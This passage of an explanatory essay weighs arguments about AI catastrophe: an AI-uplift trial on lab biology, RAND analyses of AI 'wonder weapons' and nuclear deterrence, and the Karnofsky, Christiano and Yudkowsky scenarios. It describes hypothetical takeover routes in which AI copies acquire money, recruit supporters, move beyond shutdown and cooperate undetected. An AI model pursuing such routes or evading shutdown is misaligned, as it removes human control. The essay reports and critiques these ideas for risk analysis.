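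The results were worse than specialists and superforecasters had predicted. They had expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core sequence, and 12% of those without it. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology, but both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Videos may be better than text for teaching manual skills. Yet the researchers had overestimated the importance of tacit knowledge for one task. They had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI managed it.

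Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real weapon-maker would have to obtain. But the beginners may not have known how to use the models well, and newer models are more capable. The trial is also very weak evidence about superintelligence, which could hire skilled people or use automated laboratories instead of guiding beginners.

### "Wonder weapons"

States have skilled people and laboratories, but they still need time to turn an invention into a military advantage. In testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre of the American research organisation RAND warned that AI might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the enemy could not retaliate in kind (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He also said that the ability to adopt a new technology has historically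 mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

The political scientist James Fearon considers what adoption involves in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). If an AI system had brilliant ideas about using drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories, organise production and decide how the armed forces would use the drones. That would take thousands of decisions by people who want different things and don't share everything they know. A country that let AI systems make more of these decisions could move faster, but the factories would still take time to build.

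Fearon doubts that AI could free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A successful first strike would have to destroy or disable almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps. Even if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 37%. Nobody could test the whole attack beforehand, so even a very capable system would struggle to estimate the attack's chance of success.

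The other side would also respond, perhaps by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, using decoys, making choices at random or finding other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon's argument is persuasive about an attack that has to be almost perfect, but less reassuring about a long technological lead. Submarines take years to build and serve for decades, so a navy couldn't quickly replace them if a rival learned how to find them. Nuclear deterrence also works by threatening things an enemy values, and an AI system acting on its own would have no cities to protect, although it would need electricity and data centres.

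Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction or run influence campaigns that destroy trust within a society. Neither danger requires a new kind of weapon. Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that thought its rival was about to make its nuclear forces useless might attack first, so a false claim about AI's capabilities could help cause a catastrophe. To reduce this risk, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends becoming more resilient instead of joining an all-out race.

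### Catastrophe without a new weapon

In a 2022 essay, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", Holden Karnofsky argued that human-level AI systems could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A developer that has just trained a model could therefore use the same computers to run a huge number of copies:

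copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for each copy × seconds in a year)

If training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the developer could use the same amount of computation to run about 320 million copies for a year, in line with Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million. But if each copy needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the upper end of Bostrom's range for a human brain, the number falls to about 320,000.

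Karnofsky imagined that such systems could make or steal money, recruit human supporters and move to computers that people couldn't switch off. From there they could build up their numbers and acquire robots or weapons. None of this requires more than human ability, and people have already invented weapons that can kill millions. AI systems in 2026 already show serious offensive ability in software, where tests are quick.

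But the argument needs the copies to share a goal that conflicts with human interests, and to cooperate without enough people noticing in time. titotal doubts that a million superintelligences would all cooperate, because some might gain by revealing the plan. That is plausible for systems that different companies trained differently. Copies of a single model might have much more similar goals, but they might also make the same mistakes and give themselves away.

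In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology is both a weapon and a new industrial base. Without it, a system that killed everyone would lose the people who run power stations, repair data centres and make computer chips. It would first have to build robots that could do this work, or keep people working for it. Either would probably take years.

Some accounts of catastrophe involve no sudden attack. In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as higher reported profits, and eventually lose the ability to correct them. This scenario depends on people coming to rely on AI, so doubts about nanotechnology hardly affect it.

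The general case for catastrophe therefore doesn't depend on new weapons, but Yudkowsky's scenario, in which everyone dies at once without warning, does depend on something like them. If the system had to work with ordinary factories and existing weapons, people would probably have more time to notice and respond. They might still fail to stop it, especially if they already relied on AI for defence.

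### Who has to prove what

One reader replied to titotal that people should plan for the most capable adversary they might face, as computer security experts do. In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer's calculations took. The mathematics of the codes was sound, but the proofs of security didn't cover timing. Similarly, proving that one plan would fail doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't find one that works.

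titotal answered with a parody. Suppose someone claims that a newly started AI in a sealed box could kill everyone within a minute by creating a burst of gamma rays. A physicist shows that this is absurd, and the person replies that the AI is much more intelligent than we are, so it would think of something else. If that reply is always allowed, no evidence could ever count against the claim.

Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If a superintelligence can do anything that physics permits, he argues, people can imagine endless threats and have no defence against any of them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Some people who fear superintelligence want a worldwide ban, so they may accept much of that conclusion. But assuming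 unlimited power doesn't help people choose between locks, inspections and backup systems, because it implies that none of them would work.

Cryptographers avoid this problem by stating what their adversary can do. A common type of key has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. This adversary is very powerful, but the claim is testable because anyone can refute it by finding a faster attack. People who plan for superintelligence could likewise specify an adversary with, say, a million expert-level copies and control of one data centre, but no laboratory or factory.

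The burden of proof depends on the claim. A company that wants to run a dangerous system should have to show that its safeguards are adequate, just as an engineer has to show that a bridge will stand before people drive over it. Critics don't have to prove that the bridge will fall. Someone who claims that no AI could ever overpower humanity needs an argument that covers every route, not just a refutation of the nanotechnology scenario.

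In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that with current techniques, even a significant chance of there being any survivors is too much to expect. This forecast is a stronger claim than that people should take precautions, so he can't support it just by pointing out that nobody has proved superintelligence safe. He needs reasons to think that such a system would want to act against people and would usually succeed. The possibility that it would find a method nobody has thought of is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is nearly certain.
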